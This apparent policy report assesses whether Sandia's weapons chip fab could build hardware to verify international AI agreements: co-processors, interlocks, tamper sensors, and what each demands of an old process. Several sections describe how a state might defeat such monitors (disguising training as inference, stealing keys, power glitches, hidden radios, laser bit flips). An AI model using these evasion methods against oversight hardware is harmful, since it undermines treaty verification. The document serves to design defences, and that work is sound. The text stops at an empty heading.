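# Could national laboratory chip fabs make verification hardware for AI agreements?

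## Background: government chip fabs and the case for trusted AI hardware

Sandia National Laboratories, in Albuquerque, New Mexico, runs a chip fabrication plant, or fab, that makes custom circuits for US nuclear weapons. The federal government owns the plant and guards it against sabotage, and its main production process belongs to a generation that led the industry in the mid-1990s. The fab might also be able to make devices for verifying an agreement on AI. Researchers who study such agreements describe small monitoring devices that all parties would have to trust. Nobody has built most of these devices, but many would not need the newest manufacturing technology. However, a party such as China might refuse any chip made by an American weapons laboratory.

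### Why an AI agreement might need its own hardware

Verification means any process that parties to an agreement use to check one another's compliance. An agreement on AI might require developers to test whether a powerful model could help people make weapons before they release it widely. Each government would then need to know which models the other side's companies had trained and run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that a state puts itself at a strategic disadvantage if it holds back while its rival secretly carries on. Neither state may therefore be willing to hold back without proof that the other is doing the same.

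Compliance with an AI agreement is hard to prove because the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next. These chips are AI accelerators, specialised processors such as data-centre GPUs, and companies use thousands of them to train and run large models. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite images give a rough idea of a data centre's size but not of the computations inside it. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material. Inspectors in an AI data centre, by contrast, would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

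Arms control has faced a similar problem before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, though the two looked identical from outside. Purpose-built equipment let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility complied. Harack and colleagues add that work on this equipment began years before the treaty was signed, which matters for AI.

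Accelerators already have security features. The most relevant, confidential computing, hides a customer's code and data from whoever operates the machine and lets the chip sign a statement of what software it is running. A company that rents computing power from a cloud provider can rely on this. Relying on it under a treaty is harder, because the operator is a government with the accelerators in its own buildings, years to work on them, and a motive to forge the signed statements. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper generation of chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

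Chip companies could design verification features into new AI chips. That would need the cooperation of firms such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would take several years to become a meaningful share of the world's stock. Even then, a rival could not check them, because a leading accelerator holds tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers and the known methods of mapping them destroy the chip. Nobody can prove that the next chip off the line is identical to the one dissected. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) traces Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology to an episode in 2025, when Nvidia drew a rebuke after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

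Researchers are therefore interested in separate devices that sit beside the accelerator. These include a verification co-processor that records and signs facts about the accelerator's work, an interlock module that its data must pass through, and a tamper sensor that detects attempts to open the enclosure. Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and deploy such hardware in as little as several months of focused effort. Each device would have a narrow job, which makes it easier to inspect, and the parties could make it together in a fab that uses older technology. Another advantage, according to Baker and colleagues, is that some versions would fit accelerators already in service. They also caution that states could probably get around the technical methods, whether built into accelerators or attached to them, until research and infrastructure make substantial progress.

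*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would give governments a strong reason to want verification devices. Parties would have to power off any AI hardware whose use the treaty body could not adequately verify, so a state with many accelerators would want devices that work. However, the draft assumes considerable political will. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns related devices, governments are unlikely to adopt anything similar unless they become convinced that AI may prove as dangerous as nuclear technology.

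Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how the commitment will work, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments also discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents in September, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither step requires chips in data centres, so demand for verification hardware is for now a forecast.

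### How a fab makes a chip

Engineers design a chip by describing in code what the circuit should do. Software then turns the description into a layer-by-layer map of transistors and the wires that join them. A mask maker writes each layer's pattern onto a glass plate called a mask, which works much like a photographic negative. A chip designed for one job is called an application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC.

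The fab works on wafers, thin discs of silicon with room for many copies of the chip. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and shine light through the mask to print the pattern. They then etch material away, deposit new material or implant atoms in the areas the pattern defines. Metal wiring goes on top. The work takes place in clean rooms because dust can ruin a circuit. When the layers are complete, a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips. Technicians seal each chip in a package that protects it and connects it to a circuit board. Test equipment identifies faulty chips, usually once before cutting and again after packaging.

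The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited Sandia's plant and reported that one type of ASIC made there goes through more than 600 processing steps over about 26 weeks (*NNSA Needs to Incorporate Additional Management Controls Over Its Microelectronics Activities*, 2020). Even without design time, that is hard to reconcile with the hope of deploying new verification hardware within several months. That hope looks more realistic for devices assembled from existing chips.

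A set of masks costs the same whether the fab runs ten wafers or ten thousand, so the mask cost per chip is high in a short run. Many people also handle the design, and someone at the design office, the mask shop or the fab could insert a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to the circuit. To trust the finished chip, a party would have to monitor everyone involved or find a way to examine the chip afterwards.

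### Process nodes, and why old ones survive

The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing a process node and names it by a length in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The number once described the size of features on the chip. For recent generations it is closer to a brand name, but a smaller number still means denser and faster circuits. When GAO visited, Sandia made its weapon ASICs at 350 nanometres and planned to move to 180, which would roughly halve the length and width of features and fit nearly four times as many transistors in the same area. Sandia expected the new circuits to run twice as fast. GAO put the state of the art in 2020 at 32 nanometres and below, and the leading commercial fabs have since reached nodes sold as 3 and 2 nanometres.

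Older nodes stay in production because most chips do not need to be fast. A part that switches a motor, reads a temperature or manages a battery gains little from smaller transistors, and older processes often handle high voltages better. The fab has usually paid off its equipment, and masks for large features are cheap. The same logic applies to verification. Harack and colleagues observe that a competitive AI accelerator needs leading performance, but most other functions that hardware could perform, such as sensing and data transmission, do not. They do not test this general claim against particular devices, and it would fit poorly with an interlock module that had to keep pace with the fastest links between accelerators.

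Larger features are also easier to inspect. Researchers can reliably image simple, single-layer chips built at much larger nodes, so a suspicious party could compare the finished chip with the agreed design. This stops being practical somewhere between those chips and a modern accelerator. Harack and colleagues leave finding that limit to future work, and a good part of the case for an old fab depends on where it lies.

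*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors evaluating a chip design and then confirming that a few randomly selected chips match it. Random checks work well if a cheater has to alter thousands of chips, but they offer much less assurance if one altered chip, placed at the right point in the system, would expose everything behind it.

### Why the weapons programme keeps its own fab

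The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that designs and produces US warheads, has no other source for the chips that Sandia makes. The chips help control a weapon's arming, fuzing and firing, the sequence that sets off the nuclear explosive. They must work under extreme doses of gamma rays and X-rays, a standard called strategic radiation hardening. Military satellites face radiation too, but officials told GAO that the Defense Department's chips do not have to be as radiation-hardened as NNSA's. Sandia staff said that nobody had proven smaller, denser nodes at the strategic level, which is one reason the fab has stayed with old ones.

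Unlike consumer electronics, weapons also stay in service for decades. In 2019, NNSA tests showed that commercially made electrical components would not meet the agency's reliability standards over the following 20 to 30 years. The components, none of which came from Sandia's fab, were meant for the B61-12 bomb and an upgrade of the W88 submarine warhead, and the problem delayed both by about 20 months.

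Commercial fabs also make their money on large volumes of products that they replace every few years, while NNSA wants small numbers of a part that has no commercial demand. *Pioneering trusted microelectronics for national security*, a 2025 article in the laboratory's newspaper, Sandia Lab News, describes the plant as a government foundry (a fab that makes chips to other organisations' designs) for products that strict security requirements and low volumes keep out of the commercial sector.

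The last reason is fear of sabotage. NNSA requires a supply chain it can trust, but much of the industry has moved to Asia, and foreign buyers have acquired some of the remaining American producers. The US share of world chip production fell from more than 35% in the 1990s to 12%, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia to help propel US semiconductor manufacturing*. GAO is concerned that foreign suppliers have more opportunity to corrupt a part, insert malicious code or steal the design.

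NNSA looked for alternatives to its ageing fab. In 2012, Sandia proposed a replacement that was estimated to cost $2.5 billion and take 14 years. A later review preferred two of 21 alternatives: a partnership with another government-owned fab, or a new state-of-the-art plant shared with the Defense Department, an intelligence agency and a commercial company. The prospective partners for the shared plant lost interest. An outside study then concluded that the existing fab, which dates from 1988, could last until 2040 with well-planned repairs. NNSA ended its search in 2018 and decided the next year to spend about $1 billion over two decades upgrading and sustaining the existing fab.

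The government intends to keep the fab running until 2040 whether or not anyone signs an AI agreement, so a verification programme would not have to justify the plant's existence. It would, however, have to share the plant with production of warhead parts. The reasons for owning the fab apply only partly to verification devices. Like weapon parts, these devices would probably be made in modest numbers and need to be trusted, and they might also stay in service for a long time. But they would have little use for strategic radiation hardening, which is Sandia's rarest skill. Sandia's precautions also protect the United States from sabotage by other countries, whereas a Chinese official would worry that the United States had sabotaged an American-made monitoring device.

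### What exists today

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a programme, contract or detailed proposal to make AI verification chips at Sandia. Sandia's 2025 account of its microelectronics work covers weapon parts, quantum devices, photonics and a centre that detects counterfeit components. AI comes up once, in connection with a research centre on energy-efficient computing.

The closest published idea comes from Harack and colleagues, who suggest that rival states could cooperatively produce verification hardware in "trailing-node" fabs, which make chips at older nodes. They describe the idea in general terms and list its prospects among the questions that still need research. They also advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit without learning secrets. Cooperative production at a working weapons plant would carry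 the same risk of exposing secrets.

Interest in AI verification more broadly is growing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) urges the US government to speed up development of verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could give the two countries more scope to cooperate on cross-border risks. Lucid Computing is writing software that runs inside the protected areas of AI chips, and Amodo Design re-runs portions of a workload to check what a data centre claims to have done. Neither company's method, at least as Free Times describes it, depends on a new chip from a government fab.

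So the case for Sandia has to be inferred by combining government audits and the laboratory's own publications with separate research on AI verification, much of it still theoretical. Under the Department of Energy's Strategic Partnership Program, the department's laboratories may take paid work from other federal agencies and from bodies outside the federal government. GAO put such research at about $36 million of the Sandia complex's estimated $283 million budget for 2020. The customer must cover the full cost, and the work may not hinder the department's mission or compete with the private sector. A well-funded verification programme could meet the first condition, but the ban on competing with private industry would be harder to satisfy if a commercial foundry could make the same device.

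## What each verification device has to do

Whether an old fab could make verification hardware depends on how much the hardware has to do. Engineers have worked out the requirements in most detail for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, a family of designs that attach a small, trustworthy processor to AI accelerators. The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the idea, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

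Petrie and Aarne's design consists mainly of a "guarantee processor", their name for a verification co-processor, and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and the accelerator. The processor becomes an interlock if it sits on the accelerator's data path. A tamper sensor can monitor the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution readings of an accelerator's power use, but most of their design had not yet been built.

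### Devices that report and devices that block

A reporting device gives evidence of what an accelerator has done. A blocking device can also stop the accelerator. IFP, a US think tank, compares verification hardware to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far the cars had travelled. The comparison fits reporting devices well, because an odometer records distance without limiting it, but a blocking device is closer to a speed limiter.

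If the aim is to catch cheating, the hardware only needs to make tampering visible to inspectors, because a government that secretly breaks a treaty while staying in it wants to avoid discovery. Petrie and Aarne set a higher requirement for a device that enforces rules. A government that openly abandons the treaty does not care what inspectors find and could assign thousands of specialists to breaking the device, so the hardware would have to permanently disable the accelerator before anyone could bypass the device.

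Blocking also complicates software updates. A reporting device can leave updates to the operator, because its reports show which version of the rules it checked. With a blocking device, an operator could ignore an update that tightened the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest licences that expire. Each licence would specify the oldest acceptable version of the software, and the co-processor would stop the accelerator when the licence ran out. With three-month licences, an operator could delay an update for up to three months. The device would accept an update only if enough of the parties had signed it, so that no one government could impose rules on the rest.

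A device that can block activity could also be used for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in making the devices could hide a fault in them that shuts down a rival's accelerators on a signal or introduces small errors into their computations. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

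### The verification co-processor

The co-processor is a small computer that holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to sign reports. Inspectors hold a matching public key, which they can use to check that a report came from that device and has not been changed since it was signed. They cannot use the public key to forge a signature.

To report on the accelerator's work, the device could read the accelerator's memory, the programs it receives, the traffic on its network links, its built-in counters or its power use. The Nvidia H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and link traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Counters are easy to read, but they are only as trustworthy as the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider power use harder to falsify without altering the hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*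 (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, taken with equipment from Amodo Design.

A capable state could still try to make one kind of work look like another. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Suppose training a model uses 40% of a chip's capacity and answering users' queries uses 20%. A cheater could slow the training until it also used 20%. Training would take twice as long, but a government might accept that. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the code for a short period while the inspectors record what approved work looks like. The cheater would then have to imitate a specific pattern, which is harder.

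The simplest useful job for the co-processor is to save evidence for a later inspection. At random moments, it takes a snapshot by reading some of the accelerator's memory and computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of the data change. It stores the hash with the time. Later, the developer gives inspectors the memory contents, the code and the training data. The inspectors check that the contents match the stored hash and that running the code on the training data leads from one snapshot to the next. Because the developer cannot predict when a snapshot will happen, it cannot load innocent-looking data just beforehand.

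Even hashing a chip's memory requires speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so a co-processor that hashed 100 megabytes a second would take more than 13 minutes to read all of it. In that time, a training run that updated its model every six seconds would have overwritten the model more than 100 times. A slow device would have to sample small pieces of the memory or rely on faster hardware to copy it first.

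The co-processor could also log every program that the accelerator runs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run ten programs a second and that each would take about a kilobyte to describe. Three months of logs would take up about 78 gigabytes per accelerator, far more than a small trusted chip could store. Ordinary memory chips could store the log instead, with a little secure memory on the trusted chip holding a hash that would expose any change to the log.

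A log might be false, so the most demanding version of the device also checks the accelerator's arithmetic by recomputing a random sample of results and comparing them. Petrie and Aarne would like the device to have enough computing power to keep up with one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, though they think it might need less. Even a 192nd of the older H100's computing power would be about ten trillion simple operations a second. To match that, a chip running at 100 megahertz would have to perform about 100,000 operations per clock cycle.

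The device outputs a short signed statement, which might confirm only that a workload met an agreed rule, so the developer would not have to show anyone the model. The device could also help prove where an accelerator is. A server at a known location sends a random number, and the co-processor signs it and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the device is at most 300 kilometres away. In this simple version, a chip that took 20 milliseconds to sign could not prove that it was closer than about 3,000 kilometres.

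These jobs help explain why Scher and Thiergart think an auxiliary processor needs much less performance than the AI chip. The auxiliary processor can check a sample of the AI chip's work instead of redoing all of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how well sampling works. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a cheater who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are in total, but only about a 0.3% chance if one record in a million is false.

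Scher and Thiergart also warn that a high-performance processor that both sides trust may be difficult to design. They cite OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, as a rare precedent, and note that open processors are far slower than leading AI hardware. One difficulty is that a faster processor tends to be larger and more complex, and so harder to inspect. The other is the risk of a hardware Trojan, which exists even in a slow co-processor. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique sufficient to verify a chip against a highly capable adversary.

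The worst failure would be the theft of the private key, because the thief could sign false reports on any computer. Even with its key intact, the device could sign false reports if an operator fed it false data. Data from the accelerator's memory pass through several other components before reaching the device, and any of them could change the data. An attacker could also disturb the power supply just as the device checks whether its software is genuine, so that it accepts a forged version. To counter this, designers can make the device repeat the check, or run the same instructions on processors from different manufacturers and compare the results. An operator might also unplug the device and keep using the accelerator, unless something prevents the accelerator from working without it.

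### The interlock module

An interlock prevents this by sitting on a path that data must take to reach the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne like the design because it treats the accelerator as a black box, so the parties do not need to trust the accelerator's own records. The interlock also shows how data move between accelerators. Accelerators look much alike when multiplying matrices, so the traffic between them is better evidence of whether they are training a large model together.

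An interlock has to handle more data per second the closer it is to the accelerator's core. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink connections, and 128 over the link that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour putting the interlock on the network card, which handles up to 100 gigabytes (800 gigabits) a second on recent models. Data centres can already swap in cards from other manufacturers. But accelerators in the same rack can exchange data over NVLink without using the network card. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 accelerators this way, so interlocks on its network cards would monitor only data entering or leaving the rack.

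**Encryption** lets interlocks control which accelerators can work together. The operator first declares which machines will communicate. Each interlock then asks an outside authority for permission, or checks an approved list, and obtains the public keys of the receiving machines. It generates a random session key, sends each approved recipient a separately encrypted copy, and then encrypts everything its accelerator sends. Machines outside the group cannot read the data, so an agreement could cap the number of accelerators in a training run by limiting which machines get the keys.

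The encryption method, AES-GCM, also lets the recipient detect any change to the message. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use roughly 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its wider network traffic would use about 0.5%. The load is much heavier for a small separate chip. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so an 800-gigabit-per-second link carries 6.25 billion blocks a second. A chip running at 100 megahertz would need 63 encryption circuits working in parallel, if each finished one block per clock tick. At one gigahertz it would need seven. Petrie and Aarne also want a path to 1,600 gigabits a second, which would roughly double these numbers.

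Some alternatives are less demanding. The interlock could authenticate a random selection of messages and attach meaningless codes to the rest, so that an attacker would not know which ones were safe to alter. This takes a fraction of the computation but leaves the contents readable. Alternatively, a slow trusted chip could manage the keys while faster commercial hardware does the encryption. This would suit an old fab, but the parties would also have to worry about whether they could trust the commercial hardware.

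**Logging** lets interlocks add up the computation behind a result even when many accelerators share the work. Each interlock keeps a table with one line per accelerator, showing how many operations that accelerator has done, and attaches the table to any data it sends. The receiving interlock copies any lines its own table lacks and, where both tables have a line for the same accelerator, keeps the higher figure. Separate lines prevent double counting. If accelerator A does 2,000 operations and passes its result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends the result back, the table shows 3,000 operations. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000.

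Petrie and Aarne estimate that the table would take up about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators, which would probably require a separate memory chip if an old fab made the interlock. They also address cheating by bringing in the results of an earlier training run disguised as outside data. The interlock would log a hash of all outside data so that auditors could check where it came from. It could also delay outside data long enough to make this kind of cheating too slow to be worthwhile.

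**Bandwidth limits** require much less of the chip. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between them. Pods training a model together have to keep exchanging updates to all of its parameters, while pods answering users' questions only need to pass text in and out. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, Scher and Thiergart estimate that training requires 131 gigabytes a second in each direction per pod, about 1.5 million times the roughly 85 kilobytes a second needed to answer questions.

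Better training methods could narrow the gap, so Scher and Thiergart assume that developers learn to send a hundredth as much data a hundredth as often, which cuts the bandwidth needed to about 13 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, compared with 400 gigabits on an ordinary link. At that speed, even the more efficient training would run about 100 times slower. Loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so operators would need occasional access to a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods that generate images or video might also exceed the limit. Scher and Thiergart present the figures as an illustration, but suggest that a useful interlock could be very slow.

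Cankaya and colleagues move the device to the edge of the data centre, where a typical link carries 100 gigabits a second. Their device rewrites the parts of each message that could hide a signal, evens out the timing, and records hashes of the contents. The verifier receives only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other side made. This weakens the case for making a jointly trusted chip. The device makes it hard to get the results of a secret workload out of the data centre, but it does not stop the workload from running.

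An interlock fails if data can go around it. Scher and Thiergart note that a hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone might let a pod join a distributed training run, so they suggest putting each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A stolen session key would let an attacker read or forge traffic from the machine that issued it. If the interlock breaks down, it cuts off a working accelerator. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and most of the unexpected ones came from hardware faults. A new component on every data path would add to these interruptions. Whoever controls an interlock's software can also stop the traffic, so it is hard to limit an interlock to reporting.

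### The tamper sensor

The co-processor and the interlock both depend on secret keys, and the tamper sensor protects those keys from someone who opens the case. The sensor mainly monitors a fine conductor that winds through the walls of the enclosure. Its circuit applies a small voltage, measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), and compares the reading with a value recorded when the enclosure was sealed. Drilling or cutting through the wall changes the reading. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, laser light, temperature, and sudden changes in voltage.

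If a reading falls outside the permitted range, the circuit erases the keys. The co-processor can then no longer sign reports, which inspectors would notice if each device normally sent a regular "all OK" signal. A device that blocks would have to disable the accelerator itself, though its sensor only has to send the trigger. Petrie and Aarne suggest charging capacitors during normal operation and discharging them into the chip, which could work on existing accelerators. They also describe building special fuses into the accelerator or igniting a reactive material on its surface.

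The circuit has to keep working when the accelerator has no power, since an attacker could otherwise unplug the machine before opening it. A battery therefore has to power the circuit for years. If the battery stores one amp-hour at three volts and must last five years, the circuit could draw only about 23 microamps on average, or roughly 70 microwatts. The circuit would also have to react within milliseconds, but even a slow clock could allow thousands of readings a second.

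Another option, which needs no battery, is for the device to derive its key from tiny, random electrical differences in the enclosure's conductor, so that damage to the conductor would destroy the key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Petrie and Aarne caution that reconstructing the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless an active sensor is also running.

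A tamper sensor can fail by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm. A false alarm might lead to an inspection and new keys in a reporting system, but it would needlessly destroy an expensive chip in a system that disables accelerators. A treaty that relied only on reporting might not need tamper sensors in every device, since seals and cameras could provide evidence of tampering. However, a thief who opened a device undetected could still take its key.

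### What the devices demand of silicon

Petrie and Aarne specify what the devices should do but not how many logic gates (basic building blocks of a few transistors each) they need. In the table below, "est." marks rough estimates based on ordinary chip design or simple arithmetic. The bandwidth limit and pod size are from Scher and Thiergart, and the other figures are from Petrie and Aarne. The server is one NVL72 rack tray, which holds four accelerators and four network cards.

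The biggest differences in requirements are within the device types. A co-processor that records and signs is a modest chip, but one that recomputes results is a small accelerator. An interlock that encrypts at full speed needs a very fast interface and many gates, while one that enforces a slow link needs neither. The tamper sensor needs the least logic but has the tightest power limit.

| Device | Logic gates | Memory | Clock speed | Interface speed | Standby power | Number per server |
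|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-processor that records and signs | 0.3–3 million (est.) | Under 1 MB on the chip (est.); 78 GB elsewhere for three months of logs per accelerator (est.) | 50–100 MHz (est.) | 10 KB/s of logs per accelerator | Tens of microwatts to keep the clock and key alive (est.) | 1–4 (est.) |
| Co-processor that also recomputes results | Tens of millions (est.) | Several MB on the chip (est.), plus logs | 100 MHz or more (est.) | Over 1 GB/s (est.) | Tens of microwatts (est.) | 1–4 (est.) |
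| Interlock that encrypts at full speed | About 20 million at 100 MHz; a few million at 1 GHz (est.) | 30 MB for a log of a million accelerators, plus buffers | 100 MHz–1 GHz (est.) | 800–1,600 Gb/s | Tens of microwatts (est.) | 4, one per network card (est.) |
| Interlock that limits bandwidth | 10,000–100,000 (est.) | A few KB (est.) | 10–50 MHz (est.) | 1 Mb/s in each direction | Close to zero (est.) | 1 per pod of 128 accelerators, or 32 servers |
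| Tamper sensor | A few thousand, plus analogue circuits (est.) | Under 1 KB (est.) | About 32 kHz (est.) | A single alarm line (est.) | About 70 microwatts (est.) | At least 1 per enclosure (est.) |

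## How Sandia's fab works and what it makes

Sandia makes its chips at the Microsystems Engineering, Sciences and Applications (MESA) complex, about 400,000 square feet of clean rooms, laboratories and offices on Kirtland Air Force Base. One of MESA's two fabs makes silicon chips, including the ASICs in nuclear weapons. The other makes parts from compound semiconductors, materials such as gallium arsenide that combine two or more elements. Verification devices would consist mainly of ordinary silicon logic, so the silicon fab matters more for this report.

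### The two fabs

The silicon fab dates from 1988, when it was called the Microelectronics Development Laboratory. Its building was designed to last 25 years, until 2013. GAO reported that the fab's age and dated layout raise its operating costs and cause long stoppages. In 2020 Sandia was planning to replace electrical and chemical-supply equipment listed in NNSA's records as in poor condition. A verification programme that relied on the fab would face the same stoppages.

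The silicon fab has 12,500 square feet of Class 1 clean room, according to Sandia's *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services*. Class 1 air contains at most one particle half a micron or larger per cubic foot. Staff with security clearances run MESA's equipment in three shifts, five days a week, according to Sandia's *Capabilities Overview*.

Sandia calls its work "high-mix low-volume", meaning it makes many designs and few copies of each. In a 2020 presentation, it counted 44 products, 13 of them silicon ASICs. Low-volume production suits an experimental run of verification devices better than a programme to equip every large data centre in two countries.

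Some of Sandia's design work is close to what a verification co-processor needs. *Sandia National Laboratories Microelectronics Overview* (Sanchez and Molley, 2016) lists secure microcontrollers and tamper-resistant circuits among the chips Sandia designs. The silicon fab also makes microscopic moving parts, such as gears and sensors, with a process called SUMMiT. Sandia made an earlier version of this process available through Fairchild Semiconductor, a commercial chipmaker, so that customers could buy more devices. This is a precedent for making Sandia's technology outside the laboratory, although it involved an American company and no weapon circuits.

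The compound-semiconductor fab, or MicroFab, opened in 2006. Compound semiconductors can switch very quickly, withstand high voltages and, unlike silicon, emit light efficiently. The MicroFab makes radiation-hardened transistors that handle signals and power in weapons, as well as lasers, light detectors and radio-frequency parts. An interlock on a fibre-optic link would need lasers and detectors, but it would also need silicon chips fast enough to process the data.

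### The CMOS7 process

Sandia makes its weapon ASICs with a process it calls CMOS7. CMOS, or complementary metal-oxide semiconductor, is the standard way of building digital chips. It pairs two opposite kinds of transistor, n-channel and p-channel, so that one is off whenever the other is on. Current flows mainly when the pair switches, which keeps power use low.

CMOS7 has 350-nanometre features and runs at 3.3 volts. It uses 24 masks and puts five layers of metal wiring above the transistors, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor (CMOS) 7 Radiation-Hardened Technology*. If one of these chips takes the 600 steps that GAO reported, it averages about 25 steps per mask. Over 26 weeks of five working days, a wafer would complete fewer than five steps a day. Wafers probably spend much of that time waiting, since they queue for the same machines at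 many points in the process.

By January 2025, Sandia's silicon team had halved production cycles for CMOS7 and three other processes, according to Sandia News' *National Security*. If the starting point was GAO's 26 weeks, a wafer would now take about 13, but Sandia News gives no figure in weeks.

The old node has technical advantages too. Larger transistors match one another more closely and leak less current, so they suit analogue circuits, which measure continuous quantities such as voltage or temperature. Tamper sensors make such measurements, and for them precision and low leakage matter more than speed.

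CMOS7 has also offered optional features that verification hardware could use. A poster by Sandia National Laboratories (2010) lists high-voltage transistors, memory that keeps its contents without power, and antifuses, which are links that a pulse of voltage makes permanently conductive. Engineers could use antifuses to write a permanent identity into each device. High-voltage transistors might help trigger the circuit that disables an accelerator. The newer CMOS7 fact sheet lists only extra capacitors and resistors as options, so a designer would have to ask whether Sandia still offers the features on the poster.

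### How the insulating layer protects a chip

In an ordinary chip, the transistors sit in the surface of a thick slice of silicon. Radiation passing through the slice knocks electrons loose along its path, and nearby transistors collect the freed charge as a brief pulse of current. A strong enough pulse can flip a stored bit. A nuclear explosion produces such pulses across the whole chip at once.

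CMOS7 uses silicon-on-insulator wafers instead. The transistors sit in a thin film of silicon on top of a layer of silicon dioxide glass. Charge that radiation frees below the glass cannot easily reach the transistors, so each one collects only the charge freed in the thin film. The glass also prevents a failure called latch-up. In an ordinary chip, neighbouring n-channel and p-channel transistors can accidentally form a switch that turns on and stays on, shorting the power supply until someone cuts the power or the chip burns out. The glass breaks the path through the silicon that this switch needs.

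However, the glass also causes problems. Over time, radiation leaves positive charge trapped in it, which attracts electrons to the bottom of the silicon film. There they can form a path that leaks current even when the transistor is off. The glass also isolates the film from the rest of the wafer, so charge can build up beneath a transistor's gate and amplify the next pulse.

Sandia designs its transistors to counter these effects. Its n-channel devices use a structure called the Busfet, in which one of the two terminals does not extend down to the glass, so current leaking along the bottom cannot flow between them. Connections called body ties drain charge from the film. Sandia also protects stored bits with large resistors, which slow a memory cell's response so that a brief pulse dies away before the cell can flip.

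The resistors used in this hardening slow the memory, and the body ties take up space. A monitoring device would benefit little from the hardening, though it might help against laser attacks. Attackers sometimes flip bits in security chips with a laser, which frees charge in the silicon as radiation does, and a chip that collects less charge should be harder to disturb. But Sandia built CMOS7 for weapons and satellites, and an attacker can aim a focused laser repeatedly at the weakest point, so this protection would need testing.

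### The move to eight-inch wafers

The silicon fab used 6-inch wafers until 2018, and Sandia began converting it to 8-inch wafers that August. The main reason was the supply of machines and spare parts. GAO found that suppliers were offering less and less maintenance for 6-inch machines. An 8-inch wafer also has nearly 1.8 times the area.

Sandia Lab News' *MESA fabs get an upgrade* describes how engineers modified or replaced every machine that touched a wafer. The implanter, which shoots charged atoms into the silicon, was eight feet tall and 19 years old. Construction crews tore down a wall to get it out, then raised the ceiling and reinforced the floor for its ten-foot replacement. Sandia announced in October 2019 that the fab was fully compatible with the larger wafers.

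Sandia then had to show that the new line made the same chips as the old one. Mike Holmes, the senior manager in charge, said his team had to tune hundreds of interrelated settings to get the same result on different equipment. Sandia expected to finish in 2021. It now describes the plant as a 200-millimetre (8-inch) fab with a working 350-nanometre process, so the conversion appears to have succeeded.

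The episode suggests that copying CMOS7 in a jointly run fab on neutral ground would be hard. Sandia allowed three years to re-establish the process in its own building with its own staff. A new team would have to learn the settings from the people who tuned them, and many of those people know things about weapon parts that the United States would not want to share.

### Where the 180-nanometre process stands

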